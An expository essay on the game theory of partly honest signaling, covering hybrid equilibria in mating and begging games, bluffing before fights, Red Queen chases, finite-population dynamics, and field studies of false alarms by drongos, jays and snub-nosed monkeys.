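Biologists and economists call stable partial honesty a hybrid equilibrium. Some senders lie some of the time, and receivers believe the signal some of the time. The idea goes back at least to 1993, when Johnstone and Grafen argued in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* that signals need only be honest "on average", because one population can contain senders with different strategies. They concluded that perfect honesty will almost never occur. Their model is a version of the Sir Philip Sidney game. Hamblin and Hurd (2009) explain in *When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling* that its stable outcome is a population of mostly honest senders with a small minority of cheats.

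In *Between cheap and costly signals*, Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger (2013) proposed partial honesty as an explanation for communication between parties with conflicting interests when signals cost too little to keep every sender honest.

### A mating game with some liars

Shea and colleagues adapt one of these games to mating. The senders are males of high or low quality. Every male wants to mate, but a female wants to mate only with a high-quality male. A female who refuses can still find a mate elsewhere, so refusing is worth something to her. The male's payoff comes first in each cell:

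| | Female mates | Female refuses |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality male | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Low-quality male | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A male can display or do nothing. Displaying reduces a high-quality male's fitness by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2. Full honesty is not an equilibrium. If females believed every display, a low-quality male would lose 1/2 by displaying but gain 1 from being believed, so all low-quality males would display.

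At the hybrid equilibrium, every high-quality male and a third of the low-quality males display. Females accept half of the males that display and refuse all other males. These figures imply that a quarter of all males are high-quality.

For the mixture to last, a low-quality male must do equally well by lying and by doing nothing. If he does nothing, the female refuses him and he gets 1. If he displays, he mates half the time, which is worth 1.5 on average, but he loses 0.5 by displaying, so he again gets 1. A high-quality male loses less from the same display and gets 1.25, so he always displays.

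A female must likewise do equally well by accepting or refusing a male that displays. Out of every twelve males, three are high quality and nine are low quality. All three high-quality males display, as do three of the low-quality ones, so a displaying male is equally likely to be of either kind. Mating with him earns her 2 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 1, which is also what she gets by refusing.

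A low-quality male's display is misleading by the accuracy test, because it lowers the probability of his true state from 3/4 to 1/2. Half of these lies succeed. A successful lie gives the male a payoff of 1.5 and reduces the female's payoff by 1, while a failed lie gives him 0.5. The lie persists because it benefits the liar, even though lying and doing nothing have the same average payoff. If fewer males lied, females would accept more displays, lying would have a higher payoff than doing nothing, and selection would make it more common again.

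The display carries 0.31 bits of information about quality, compared with 0.81 bits if it were fully honest. The females' acts carry only 0.07 bits, because females reject half of the high-quality males.

The model's payoffs imply that this information does not benefit females on average. A female who ignored all displays would do best by refusing every male, for a payoff of 1, which is exactly what females average at the hybrid equilibrium. Low-quality males also get 1, as they would without signals. Only high-quality males benefit, getting 1.25 instead of 1. Under full honesty, females would also average 1.25.

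### Penalties, lying and belief

The same two conditions give the rates of lying and belief for other payoffs. Let G be what a male gains when a female accepts him instead of refusing, and let c be what a lie costs a low-quality male. He is indifferent between lying and doing nothing when

share of displays that females accept = c / G

Let h be the share of males that are of high quality. Suppose that a female gains g by accepting a high-quality male and loses l by accepting a low-quality one. She is indifferent when

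share of low-quality males who lie = hg / [(1 − h)l]

The cost of lying appears only in the formula for belief. The rate of lying depends on the female's payoffs and on how many males have something true to advertise. The reason is that each side's behavior has to keep the other side indifferent. The following figures are calculations from the model, with one change at a time to the original game:

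| | Low-quality males who lie | Displays that females accept | High-quality male's payoff | Female's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Lying costs 3/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1.50 | 1 |
| A third of males are of high quality | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Accepting a low-quality male earns the female −1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Lying costs more than 1 | 0 | All | 1.75 | 1.25 |

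Surprisingly, the heavier penalty in the second row does not reduce lying in the long run. It does at first. If females still accept half of all displays, a liar who faces a penalty of 3/4 gets only 0.75, so lying declines. But as it declines, displays become more reliable. Once only 20% of low-quality males lie, 62.5% of displaying males are of high quality, and a female who accepts one of them gets 1.25 on average. Females therefore accept more displays, until they accept three in four. At that point lying again gives the same payoff as doing nothing, and the rate of lying returns to a third.

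Successful lies become more common as the penalty for lying rises, from one encounter in eight when the penalty is 1/2 to three in sixteen when it is 3/4. The penalty benefits high-quality males, whose gain from signaling always equals the penalty minus the payoff they themselves lose by signaling. Females don't benefit until the penalty exceeds the gain from a successful lie, which is 1 in this game. Lying then stops, and the females' payoff jumps to 1.25.

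The third row is also counterintuitive. When there are more high-quality males, more of the other males lie, because females can tolerate more liars before displays stop being worth accepting. In both the first and third rows, half of all displays come from liars, because that proportion leaves females indifferent between accepting and rejecting a display. If half or more of the males are of high quality, females do at least as well by accepting males without any signal, and this mixture no longer exists.

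Lying becomes less common when a female loses more by believing a lie. If she loses 2 instead of 1 by accepting a low-quality male, she is indifferent only when two displays in three are honest. The rate of lying then falls by half, but her average payoff is still 1.

All of this assumes that the penalty for lying is the same however many others lie, but disapproval may depend on how common lying is. In the trust game of *When is Trust Robust?* (2024), which involves no signals, the social penalty for cheating depends on how common cheating is, so an equilibrium with little cheating and high trust can exist alongside one with much cheating and low trust. If lying carries a similar penalty, a population's history may matter as much as its payoffs in determining how common lying is.

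### Circling the equilibrium

A population may not reach a hybrid equilibrium even if it is stable, and best responses do not lead straight to it. If only high-quality males display, females do best by accepting every display. Low-quality males then do best by displaying too, and once all of them do, females do best by refusing everyone. Kane and Zollman compare the corresponding cycle in the Sir Philip Sidney game to matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The signaling game differs in that, if receivers never respond, even honest senders do better to stop signaling, and the population can fall into pooling.

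Under the replicator dynamics, behavior shifts gradually and the population cycles. Suppose that all high-quality males display, 10% of low-quality males lie, and females accept half of all displays. About 77% of displaying males are then high-quality, so acceptance spreads. It peaks at 79%, when a third of low-quality males lie. Lying keeps spreading as long as females accept more than half of displays, and it reaches 65%. Most displays are false by then, so acceptance falls as low as 21%, lying drops back to 10%, and the cycle repeats.

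Over a full loop, acceptance and lying average exactly their equilibrium values. Lying grows when females accept more than half of displays and shrinks when they accept fewer. Because lying ends the loop where it began, the growth and shrinkage must cancel, so acceptance averages one half. By the same reasoning, lying averages one third. Females' payoff still averages 1. When acceptance is at its lowest, 21%, a high-quality male loses by displaying, since he needs 25% to break even. But he gains on average over the whole loop, which is why honest displays survive the periods of low acceptance.

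In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Wagner found the same motion in Spence's job market. Suppose employers ask for only half a year of school, which is too little to keep less able workers out. At the hybrid equilibrium, all able workers enroll, and the share of less able workers who enroll equals the share of able workers in the population. Half of employers treat schooling as proof of ability, because the cost of half a year is half the wage gain. Populations that start near this mixture quickly spiral toward a state in which every able worker enrolls. After that, the share of less able workers who enroll and the share of employers who treat schooling as proof of ability cycle around the equilibrium forever.

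The replicator dynamics neither pull a population inward from its closed loop nor push it outward, so, as Wagner points out, a small change to the equations can turn the loops into spirals in either direction. Random mutation makes them spiral inward by continually adding individuals with whichever behavior is currently rare, which dampens each swing. The population comes to rest close to the hybrid equilibrium, though not exactly at it. Kane and Zollman report that, in a game similar to theirs, mutation makes the hybrid equilibrium more important.

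A different kind of learning has a similar effect. Wagner proves that if a few individuals at a time switch to whatever works best against the current population, behavior near the mixture settles into it. People who think about what others are doing may therefore reach a steady rate of lying more easily than those who only imitate success.

### Partial honesty compared with full honesty

Kane and Zollman compared how often full and partial honesty evolve in randomly generated Sidney games. In the games where full honesty was an equilibrium, it often had little chance of evolving. They then generated 1,000 games in which the signal cost too little for full honesty but a hybrid equilibrium existed, and ran each one from 1,000 random starting populations. They ran these games for 50,000 generations instead of 10,000 because populations change slowly near the mixture. Partial honesty was much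 more likely to evolve in these games than full honesty had been in the others.

The hybrid equilibrium was most likely when the signal's cost was low but not close to zero. A possible reason is that, under the formula for belief, the share of signals that receivers believe approaches zero as the cost of lying does. The hybrid equilibrium then becomes almost the same as a population in which receivers never respond.

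Two separate sets of games can't show what a single population would do if both outcomes were open to it. Kane and Zollman therefore gave the child in the game two signals. One cost enough to support full honesty and the other did not. They again generated 1,000 random games. In the great majority, more starting populations ended in partial honesty with the cheap signal than in full honesty with the expensive one. (The game can also have a mixture that uses both signals, but only if its parameters satisfy an exact equation, which random draws have no chance of doing.)

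Full honesty did better than partial honesty only when both signals had almost no cost. In this game, the costlier signal has to cost more than a healthy child would gain by lying. If that cost is close to zero, the gain must be tiny too, so the interests of parent and child barely conflict. This is therefore a weak exception, and partial honesty did better where the conflict of interest was substantial.

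Wagner simulated a similar contest in a job-market game. For less able workers, the high-cost level of education cost 1.025, just above the 1 they could gain, and the cost of the low-cost level varied between 0.2 and 0.9. At every cost tested, more of the 1,000 random starts led to the mixture than to full honesty. This held both for learners who imitate and for learners who nearly always choose the best response. Most starts ended in partial honesty or in no communication.

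These results are evidence against honesty that depends on costly signals more than against honesty in general. In the Sidney game, the first honest senders bear the cost of a signal before anyone responds to it. They would lose nothing if only liars bore that cost. Kane and Zollman did not simulate that case, and they caution that their study compares full honesty with only one alternative. Their model also has only two states of need and two responses. Little is known about whether hybrid equilibria exist when need and signals vary continuously.

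### Finite populations and noise

The replicator equations describe an infinitely large population without chance effects. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2024), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, instead simulated individual senders and receivers, with the random variation that real evolution involves. Populations moved toward hybrid equilibria where these existed, but rates of lying and belief then kept swinging around the predicted values, often drastically.

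The data and code that Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton published with the paper describe the simulations. Each sender has its own probability of signaling and each receiver its own probability of responding, and both change through small mutations. Some runs began with everyone honest and others with no signaling, and each lasted a million generations. The example settings have 1,000 senders and 1,000 receivers, and each individual plays with ten partners per generation. A third of the senders are the kind receivers want to accept. Signaling lowers these senders' payoff by 0.1 and the others' by 0.5, while acceptance raises every sender's payoff by 1. With these values, the formulas above predict that half of the other senders will lie and that receivers will believe half of all signals.

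The three researchers compared each run's average behavior over the last 200,000 generations with the predicted values to decide which equilibrium it had reached. This test is sensible but lenient, because a population that circles the equilibrium has the right averages even if it is rarely near them. Such swings are not surprising, since chance keeps moving a finite population from one loop to another, and selection alone does little to bring it back.

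In a real population, a hybrid equilibrium could look like honest signaling with a few errors. Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger suggest looking at receivers as well as senders, because receivers at a hybrid equilibrium should differ in how readily they respond to the same signal. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton add that the oscillations might also reveal the mixture.

### Bluffing before a fight

In the mating game, receivers limit lying by trusting signals less. Lying can also stay limited when receivers never change their behavior, as in a model of animal contests that Magnus Enquist introduced in 1985. Two animals, each either weak or strong, want the same resource. Before they fight, each gives one of two signals that take no effort to make. Honest strong animals give signal A, and honest weak ones give B. A weak animal retreats from A, while a strong animal attacks a rival that also gives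 A. A bluffer is a weak animal that gives A. It scares off honest weak rivals but is beaten in a fight whenever it meets a strong one.

Some invented numbers show how bluffers and honest animals can coexist. Suppose that half of the animals are strong, the resource is worth 20, and a fight between two weak animals costs each of them 6. A bluffer that meets a strong animal loses 13, and two bluffers that meet fare as if they had fought. A weak animal's average payoffs are:

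| | Against a strong animal | Against an honest weak animal | Against a bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest weak animal | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Bluffer | −13 | 20 | 4 |

If no one bluffs, an honest weak animal averages 2 and the first bluffer averages 3.5, so bluffing spreads. If half of the weak animals bluff, honest ones average 1 and bluffers lose 0.5 on average, so bluffing declines. The two strategies do equally well, at 1.5 each, when a quarter of weak animals bluff. The population can maintain this mixture if a quarter of weak animals always bluff or if every weak animal bluffs a quarter of the time.

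In the fighting game, a heavier penalty does reduce lying. Raising the loss from a beating from 13 to 14.5 cuts the share of weak animals that bluff from a quarter to an eighth, and at 16 bluffing disappears. Penalties work differently in the two games because receivers behave differently. Females at the hybrid equilibrium are indifferent, so a small change in the number of liars is enough to make them more trusting. Weak animals in the fighting game would lose heavily by standing up to signal A, so they retreat from it whether a quarter or an eighth of weak animals bluff. A heavier penalty therefore changes the number of bluffers rather than how receivers respond. The claim that penalties raise belief and leave lying unchanged applies only where receivers are indifferent between believing and disbelieving the signal.

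### When mixtures fail to appear

Researchers have disputed whether bluffing mixtures evolve. In 2009, Szalai and Számadó simulated an extended version of Enquist's game and found many stable mixtures, including some in which strong animals signaled weakness. Helgesen and colleagues objected in 2013 that these simulations allowed only eight strategies and used questionable payoffs. In their own simulations, no mixture with bluffers evolved.

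In *When honesty and cheating pay off*, Számadó (2017) tried to find out which assumptions caused the disagreement. The new simulations allowed all 36 behaviorally distinct strategies in the game. Számadó varied the payoffs, the strategies present at the start, and the values of the resource and of fighting. Most runs used 3,000 parameter combinations from regions where signaling had evolved in the 2009 study, with ten runs for each combination.

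Allowing more strategies had the least effect. Honest and mixed populations still evolved readily if the other assumptions from 2009 stayed the same. The critics' payoffs made mixtures rarer but did not eliminate them overall, though in one region of parameters they went from almost universal to almost absent.

The starting population had a much larger effect. When it contained a random assortment of all 36 strategies, most runs ended with no signaling. Honest signaling declined at least as much as bluffing. The parameters Helgesen and colleagues had chosen were also unusually unfavorable to communication. With those values, populations without signaling dominated regardless of which payoffs and starting strategies Számadó used. Signaling vanished almost completely only when all four assumptions matched the critics'.

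Számadó argues that random starts are unrealistic, because signals usually develop from cues that already carry some information, such as the first movements of an attack. This is reasonable and close to what Biernaskie and colleagues say about tails. But the eight starting strategies in the more favorable runs already included honest signalers and bluffers that could exploit them. Those runs show that selection can preserve such a mixture and adjust its proportions, even when many other strategies can arise by mutation. They are weaker evidence about how the mixture first arises. Bluffing benefits an animal only if some opponents already retreat from the signal, and opponents have no reason to retreat until strong animals use it more often than weak ones do.

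## Misleading signals outside equilibrium

A game with no informative equilibrium can still produce informative signals, because the population may never reach an equilibrium. In *Chaos and the Explanatory Significance of Equilibrium*, Skyrms argued that how much an equilibrium explains depends on the process by which strategies change. He also made the stronger claim that equilibrium is no longer the central explanatory concept once we take that process seriously.

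### A chase in a game of pure conflict

Elliott Wagner's *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (2012) examines the case least favorable to communication, in which the two sides' interests are completely opposed and sending a signal doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff. The payoffs resemble rock-paper-scissors. In each state, one act wins for the receiver, one wins for the sender and the third is a draw. As in other constant-sum games, neither side benefits from signals at equilibrium. But under the replicator dynamics the populations don't reach equilibrium, and their signals continue to carry varying amounts of information. Huttegger and colleagues call this a "Red Queen" chase, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

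To follow one round, name the states and acts rock, paper and scissors. The receiver wins if its act beats the state, and the sender wins if the state beats the act. Suppose that signal A happens to come from rock more often than from the other states:

| Signal A comes mostly from | Receivers learn to answer A with | Senders who then gain by using A |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | Those in scissors |
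| Scissors | Rock | Those in paper |
| Paper | Scissors | Those in rock |

In a hypothetical example, the three states are equally likely, and signal A comes from rock 60% of the time and from paper and scissors 20% of the time each. A receiver that answers A with paper wins 60% of the time and loses 20%, so this response spreads. Senders in rock now lose by sending A and move to other signals. Senders in scissors start to use it, because scissors beats paper. When the first of them send A, the signal is deceptive because it lowers the probability of their true state from 33% to 20% and they profit from the receiver's mistake.

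As more senders in scissors adopt A, it stops meaning rock. Suppose A now comes from scissors 60% of the time. Receivers that still answer with paper lose 60% of the time and win 20%. A still carries 0.21 bits of information, as much as before, and a receiver could use it by switching to rock. Receivers do switch, which gives senders in paper a reason to adopt A, and after three such turns A means rock again. Signals mislead during this cycle because receivers are responding to an old code, and they stay informative because senders need a code that receivers have not yet learned.

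Wagner describes the motion as chaotic. It is still deterministic, since the present mix of strategies fixes every later one. But two populations that start out almost identical move further and further apart, until knowing what A means in one does not help predict what it means in the other. A chaotic path also never repeats exactly, so an observer cannot tell from past rounds when the next turn will come.

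Huttegger and colleagues attribute the lasting information to a "strange attractor", a complicated pattern that nearby paths move toward, but Wagner found no attractors in his own analysis. Selection in this game neither pulls a population toward equilibrium nor pushes it away, so how far the population strays depends on where it started.

### Honesty in a small population

Small populations can do better still and signal perfectly most of the time in a game whose only equilibria convey nothing. Huttegger and colleagues give an example, with the sender's payoff first in each cell:

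| | Act high | Act low |
|---|---|---|
| State high | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| State low | 1, 0 | 0.8, 1 |

The state is high 40% of the time and low otherwise, and signals have no direct effect on payoffs. Receivers want their act to match the state, while senders always prefer the high act. If receivers believed a signal for "high", senders would use it in both states, so full honesty is not an equilibrium. At every equilibrium, signals carry no information and receivers always choose the low act.

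The population changes by a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a population of fixed size. Everyone plays everyone else in both roles. Then a randomly chosen individual dies and a copy of another replaces it, with more successful individuals more likely to be copied. Selection is strong, meaning that only payoffs in the game matter for reproduction. Mutation is so rare that the population contains at most one mutant strategy at a time. Under these rules, the population spends 57% of its time signaling perfectly, only 19% in equilibrium, and the other 24% in patterns that are neither perfect signaling nor equilibria.

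The average payoffs explain most of this:

| Pattern | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling: receivers always act low | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Honesty: signals reveal the state and receivers believe them | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Exploitation: senders always signal "high" and receivers believe them | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Moving from pooling to honesty raises both payoffs by 0.40. Moving from honesty to exploitation raises the sender's payoff by only another 0.12, so the population leaves honesty less readily than it leaves pooling. Exploitation does not last either, because a receiver gets 0.60 instead of 0.40 by ignoring the signal and taking the low action. This switch returns the population to pooling, and the sequence can start again.

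The result holds for a wide range of selection strengths and state probabilities, but it fades as the population grows. Huttegger and colleagues don't give the population size behind the 57%. They explain the fading by noting that the Moran process in a very large population approaches a version of the replicator dynamics, under which this game produces no communication. A calculation from the payoffs shows what changes. It gives the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over the whole population:

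| Population size | Honest mutant among poolers | Exploiter among honest individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.8% | 15.5% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.1% |

The honest mutant in this calculation uses the poolers' signal to mean "low", so it does as well as they do, and no better until it meets another individual with the same code. In a population of ten, a second honest individual makes up a ninth of its partners, but in a population of a thousand, honest individuals must multiply by luck for a long time before they meet often enough to benefit. An exploiter has a small advantage immediately, because everyone it meets already believes the signal. As the population grows, the exploiter's chance of success levels off at about 6%, while the honest mutant's keeps falling.

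Related models give similar results when players send signals before another game and the signals don't directly affect payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by not cooperating, a small population with many available signals may spend most of its time cooperating, even though the only equilibrium is for nobody to cooperate.

### Speed of adaptation when senders gain by misleading

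If neither side can win for good in a large population, it is natural to ask whether the side that adapts faster has an advantage. Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their game, a sender sees the result of a coin toss and either reports it truthfully or lies, and a receiver either believes the report or assumes the opposite. The sender earns b_s if the receiver gets the result wrong and loses c_s otherwise. The receiver earns b_r for getting it right and loses c_r otherwise. What matters is how much more is at stake for one side than for the other:

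γ = (b_r + c_r) / (b_s + c_s)

The side with more at stake adapts faster, because payoff differences drive imitation. When γ is below 1, that side is the senders.

In an infinite population, lying spreads while more than half of receivers believe reports, and belief spreads while fewer than half of senders lie. The two shares circle forever around one half. If x is the share of senders who lie and y is the share of receivers who believe, then

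y(1 − y) × [x(1 − x)]^γ

never changes. Speed affects the shape of the loop but gives neither side a lasting advantage, since receivers are right half the time on average whatever γ is. But the faster side swings more widely. With γ = 0.5, and starting with half of senders lying and 10% of receivers believing, belief moves between 10% and 90% while lying moves between about 3% and 97%.

Those wide swings can eliminate a strategy from a finite population. At the low point, a population of 100 senders has only about three liars left, and chance can easily remove them. Vieira and Fontanari's model has no mutation, so a lost strategy never returns. Once every sender tells the truth, receivers who believe them do better and take over. If the truth-tellers disappear instead, the disbelievers take over. Either way, receivers end up guessing right every time. When receivers have more at stake, the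 receiver population usually loses a strategy first, and the senders win. For example, once every receiver disbelieves every report, senders can mislead them all by telling the truth.

The slower side's chance of winning approaches 100% as the population grows, with a sharp switch at γ = 1. The average time until both populations are uniform is fairly short, growing only in proportion to their size. Starting shares matter mainly in small populations. For example, suppose that only 10% of receivers believe at first and that receivers adapt much more slowly than senders. Truthful senders do better against the many disbelievers, so all senders become truthful before receivers have changed much. The rare believers then take over.

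A population in which every sender tells the truth and every receiver believes it counts as a win for the receivers, but a single liar could exploit it. It lasts only because the model has no mutation to introduce one. With even occasional mutation, senders and receivers would start changing strategies again. When the senders win, signals still carry information. In all four possible outcomes every sender follows the same rule, so each report carries a full bit about the coin, and receivers lose only by taking it to mean the opposite. Vieira and Fontanari infer that subtle, low-risk manipulation works better in the long run than high-stakes deception, and they give examples from social media. This inference goes well beyond the model, which has only one kind of lie and in which stakes affect only the speed of imitation.

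Individuals that learn during their lives can respond faster than a population can evolve by selection. Smead (2014), in *Deception and the Evolution of Plasticity*, compares games of common, opposed and partly aligned interests and finds that partial alignment favors learners most. They do well by learning when to deceive others and when to trust them. In common-interest games, selection usually eliminates the ability to learn.

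### How much depends on the rule for changing strategies

With equal stakes, the coin game has the structure of matching pennies. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, studied that game under two rules. In one, an individual compares its payoff with that of one other individual and is more likely to copy it if the other did better. The other rule is the Moran process, in which an individual reproduces according to how its payoff compares with its population's average. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but the outcomes are not:

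| Rule | Small population | Large population | Infinite population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with one other individual | Spirals outward | Spirals outward, more slowly | Circles forever |
| Moran process | Spirals outward | Spirals inward | Settles at the half-and-half mixture |

In the coin game, these differences determine whether reports are informative. When a population spirals outward, all senders end up following one rule, so their reports carry a full bit of information. In a population that circles, the amount of information in reports rises and falls. Reports carry no information at the half-and-half mixture, as the equilibrium analysis predicts.

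The spiral turns inward because the Moran process divides each side's speed of change by a quantity that rises with its average payoff. This slows the winning side, which is moving toward an extreme, and speeds up the losing side, which is moving back toward the middle, so each loop is smaller than the last. *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes* (2007) shows that an infinite population therefore converges to the mixture from any starting point at which all strategies are present.

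In a small population, chance outweighs this pull. Claussen (2007), in *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*, simulated the Moran process with 50 individuals on each side, and strategies disappeared within a few generations. With 10,000 on each side, the population spiraled inward and stayed near the mixture for a very long time. Claussen also proved that rules based on payoff differences between pairs of individuals never produce the inward drift at any population size. Vieira and Fontanari's imitators follow a rule of this kind, so their result for large populations probably depends on that rule.

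Mutation also matters, because it dampens the loops around a hybrid equilibrium and ended communication at C = 0 in Martínez and Godfrey-Smith's random games. Huttegger and colleagues explain that, in general, small changes to the replicator equations can qualitatively change the outcome of a signaling game. Wagner's chase therefore shows that signals can keep carrying information without an informative equilibrium, but it is weak evidence that real opponents communicate this way. Together, the results support Skyrms's first claim better than his second. Whether equilibrium is a good guide depends on the process, and under some plausible processes it is a very good one.

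### What an observer sees at one moment

A field study or an audit often records behavior over a short period. In the infinite-population version of the coin game with γ = 0.5, observers who arrived at four different points on the same loop would record the following:

| Senders who lie | Receivers who believe | Receivers who are right | What the observer might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 75% | Signaling is mostly honest |
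| 90% | 82% | 25% | Receivers are gullible |
| 90% | 18% | 75% | Receivers have learned to see through lies |
| 10% | 18% | 25% | Honest senders face unreasonable distrust |

Each description is accurate for its moment but not for the system as a whole. The payoffs and the individuals' abilities never change. Reports carry 0.53 bits at all four points, so measuring information would not distinguish them either. The first observer makes the most tempting mistake by inferring from honest behavior that the two sides' interests agree or that something punishes lying. Someone who sampled Huttegger and colleagues' small population would find perfect honesty more than half the time and could draw the same wrong conclusion.

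The first row also looks like a hybrid equilibrium, with a few liars among many honest senders and some skeptical receivers, but the payoffs differ. At a hybrid equilibrium, a sender that could profit from lying does equally well by not lying. In the first row, a lie misleads the receiver 82% of the time and the truth only 18%, so lying is about to spread. An observer who cannot return later should therefore measure how much senders currently gain by lying as well as how common lying is.

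## Evidence from animals and laboratory experiments

Aligned interests, a stable mixture of honest and lying senders, or one moment in a cycle can all produce the same record of mostly honest signals. Counting lies therefore cannot show which model describes a species. The models differ more in how individuals vary and in what happens as lying spreads:

| Model | Senders in the same state | Receivers of the same signal | If lying becomes more common |
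|---|---|---|---|
| Full honesty, because lying does not pay | All signal alike | All respond alike | Liars do worse, and lying declines |
| Hybrid equilibrium | Some lie and some don't | Some believe and some don't | Receivers believe less, and lying falls back |
| Bluffing before fights | Some weak animals bluff | All weak animals retreat | Bluffers meet each other more often and gain less |
| Chase outside equilibrium | Habits change over time | Responses lag behind the senders | Receivers stop trusting the signal, and senders move to another |

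Low signal costs are weaker evidence. They count against the idea that honesty requires waste, but they don't distinguish among a hybrid equilibrium, a signal that would be costly only for liars, and cheap talk between parties with shared interests.

### Telling a stable mixture from error

Kane and Zollman suggest that researchers could apply new statistical tests to existing data to tell a hybrid equilibrium from honest signaling with errors.

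Players making mistakes would usually err in both directions. In the mating game, for example, some high-quality males would fail to display, and some females would accept males that had not displayed. Neither happens at that game's hybrid equilibrium.

But mistakes can be one-sided, so payoffs are a better test. A low-quality male at the hybrid equilibrium gets 1 whether he lies or not. Suppose instead that a false display costs him 1.25 and that females accept every display. He then gets 0.75 by displaying and 1 by doing nothing, so his display is a mistake and selection will make such displays rarer.

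Receivers also behave differently in the two cases. Every female does best to accept all displays if only a few are mistakes, and to refuse them all if most are. Some females have reason to accept while others refuse only when displays are just reliable enough to make the two responses equally good. Random error would produce that level of reliability only by coincidence, whereas selection keeps a population circling around it at a hybrid equilibrium. But females may also respond differently because their circumstances differ. One with few other mates to choose from may accept a male that another would refuse, so researchers have to compare receivers for whom the same response has the same value.

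Changing the payoffs in an experiment would be the clearest way to test whether misleading signals reflect a hybrid equilibrium or are mistakes. At a hybrid equilibrium, lying should become rarer if females lose more by believing a lie. A heavier penalty for lying that is still smaller than the gain from a successful lie should eventually make females accept signals more often, without changing how often signalers lie. We would not expect mistakes to follow this pattern.

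### False alarms by fork-tailed drongos

Fork-tailed drongos are African birds that follow other animals, warn them of predators and sometimes steal their food. When a drongo sees a predator and gives an alarm call, nearby meerkats or pied babblers (another small bird) run for cover. If one of them has found a large piece of food, the drongo may give an alarm with no predator in sight and take the food when the animal flees. National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* reports that Tom Flower followed 50 drongos for eleven months and found that half of their thefts from these species involved a false alarm.

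In a later study, Flower and two colleagues (2014) observed 64 drongos in the Kalahari Desert and recorded 688 attempted thefts in 847.5 hours. Stolen food made up 23% of the drongos' intake by weight. The victims still benefit from listening to the drongos' alarm calls, because they can spend less time watching for predators and more time finding food. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes the false alarms as something babblers must tolerate in return for better protection.

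Suppose that ignoring a real alarm harms a babbler, on average, 50 times as much as losing a meal to a false one. Fleeing is then the better response as long as more than one alarm in 51 is real. Females in the mating game, by contrast, stop accepting displays once more than half are false. A strong response to a signal is therefore poor evidence that the signal is usually honest.

Flower's team used recordings to show that babblers respond less to a call they have just heard. The researchers gave food to 22 babblers in 11 groups and played each bird sets of three alarms, 20 minutes apart, which matches the natural rate. In half of the sets, all three calls were of one type, either a drongo's own alarm or its imitation of a starling's alarm. In the other half, the third call was of a different type from the first two. Babblers that heard the same type three times resumed feeding sooner after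 the third call, but when the third call was different, they stopped feeding for as long as before.

Wild drongos take advantage of this. Each has between 9 and 32 types of alarm call, many of them copied from other species. In 151 repeated attempts to rob the same target, drongos changed their call 74% of the time, and more often after a failure. After failing, they were also more likely to succeed with a new call than with the old one. These last two results are only just statistically significant, and the comparison of success rates rests on 60 attempts in which the drongos chose when to switch. The evidence from the recordings is firmer because the researchers controlled which calls the babblers heard.

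A drongo could come to switch calls just by repeating calls that worked and dropping calls that failed, much like the learners with urns, without any idea of what babblers believe. Flower cautions that different mechanisms can produce such behavior.

The babblers' weakening response is the kind of feedback that limits lying at a hybrid equilibrium. But the drongos' switching fits the chase in Wagner's model better, because drongos gain by moving to a signal that receivers have not yet learned to distrust. The chase is less extreme than Wagner's, since both species benefit from true alarms. No one has shown that lying and not lying benefit a drongo equally, as a hybrid equilibrium requires. Flower's 2014 study also counts theft attempts, not the share of all alarms that are false, so its data cannot be used to test a predicted rate of lying.

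### Trust that depends on the caller

Flower suggests that victims could defend themselves by judging the caller instead of the call. Siberian jays do something like this. They live in groups that defend territories, and they give warning calls when they see a perched predator. Neighbors sometimes intrude and give the same calls when there is no predator, to get at food. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded warnings to wild breeding jays. The breeders fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their own group than when it was a neighbor or a stranger.

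A researcher could easily mistake the jays' selective trust for a hybrid equilibrium. Recording only the type of call would show jays sometimes responding to a warning and sometimes ignoring it, but sorting the records by caller explains much of this variation. The pattern fits the models of reputation and repeated meetings better, because former companions have cooperated with the breeder and intruders have not. The recordings do not show how often intruders' warnings are false or whether a former companion would lose this trust by lying.

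It can also be hard to establish that a call is deceptive. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* (2023) found that alarms without an apparent danger became more frequent when competition for food was high. Females gave them more often than other monkeys did. A mixture would produce this kind of variation among senders. Yet monkeys that heard the alarms responded most when competition was highest, whereas growing distrust would make them respond less. How often they fled depended only on the time since the previous alarm.

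The researchers found too little evidence to conclude that the monkeys had any defense against deception. They also noted that the call may be a general alert or a sign of distress in a crowd, in which case its timing is weak evidence of deception. Playing recordings of both kinds of alarm could show whether receivers treat them alike, but the researchers did not run this test.

### Begging and the cost of a signal

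A begging chick is the standard illustration of the Sir Philip Sidney game, so the cost of begging matters for the theory. Field and laboratory evidence on this cost is mixed. Kane and Zollman list several studies that failed to find a large cost, including J. P. McCarty's 1996 work on the energy nestling songbirds spend on begging and a 1999 study of predation and begging calls in wood warblers. They also cite a 1997 study of begging and predation, by S. M. Leech and M. L. Leonard, as finding a high cost.

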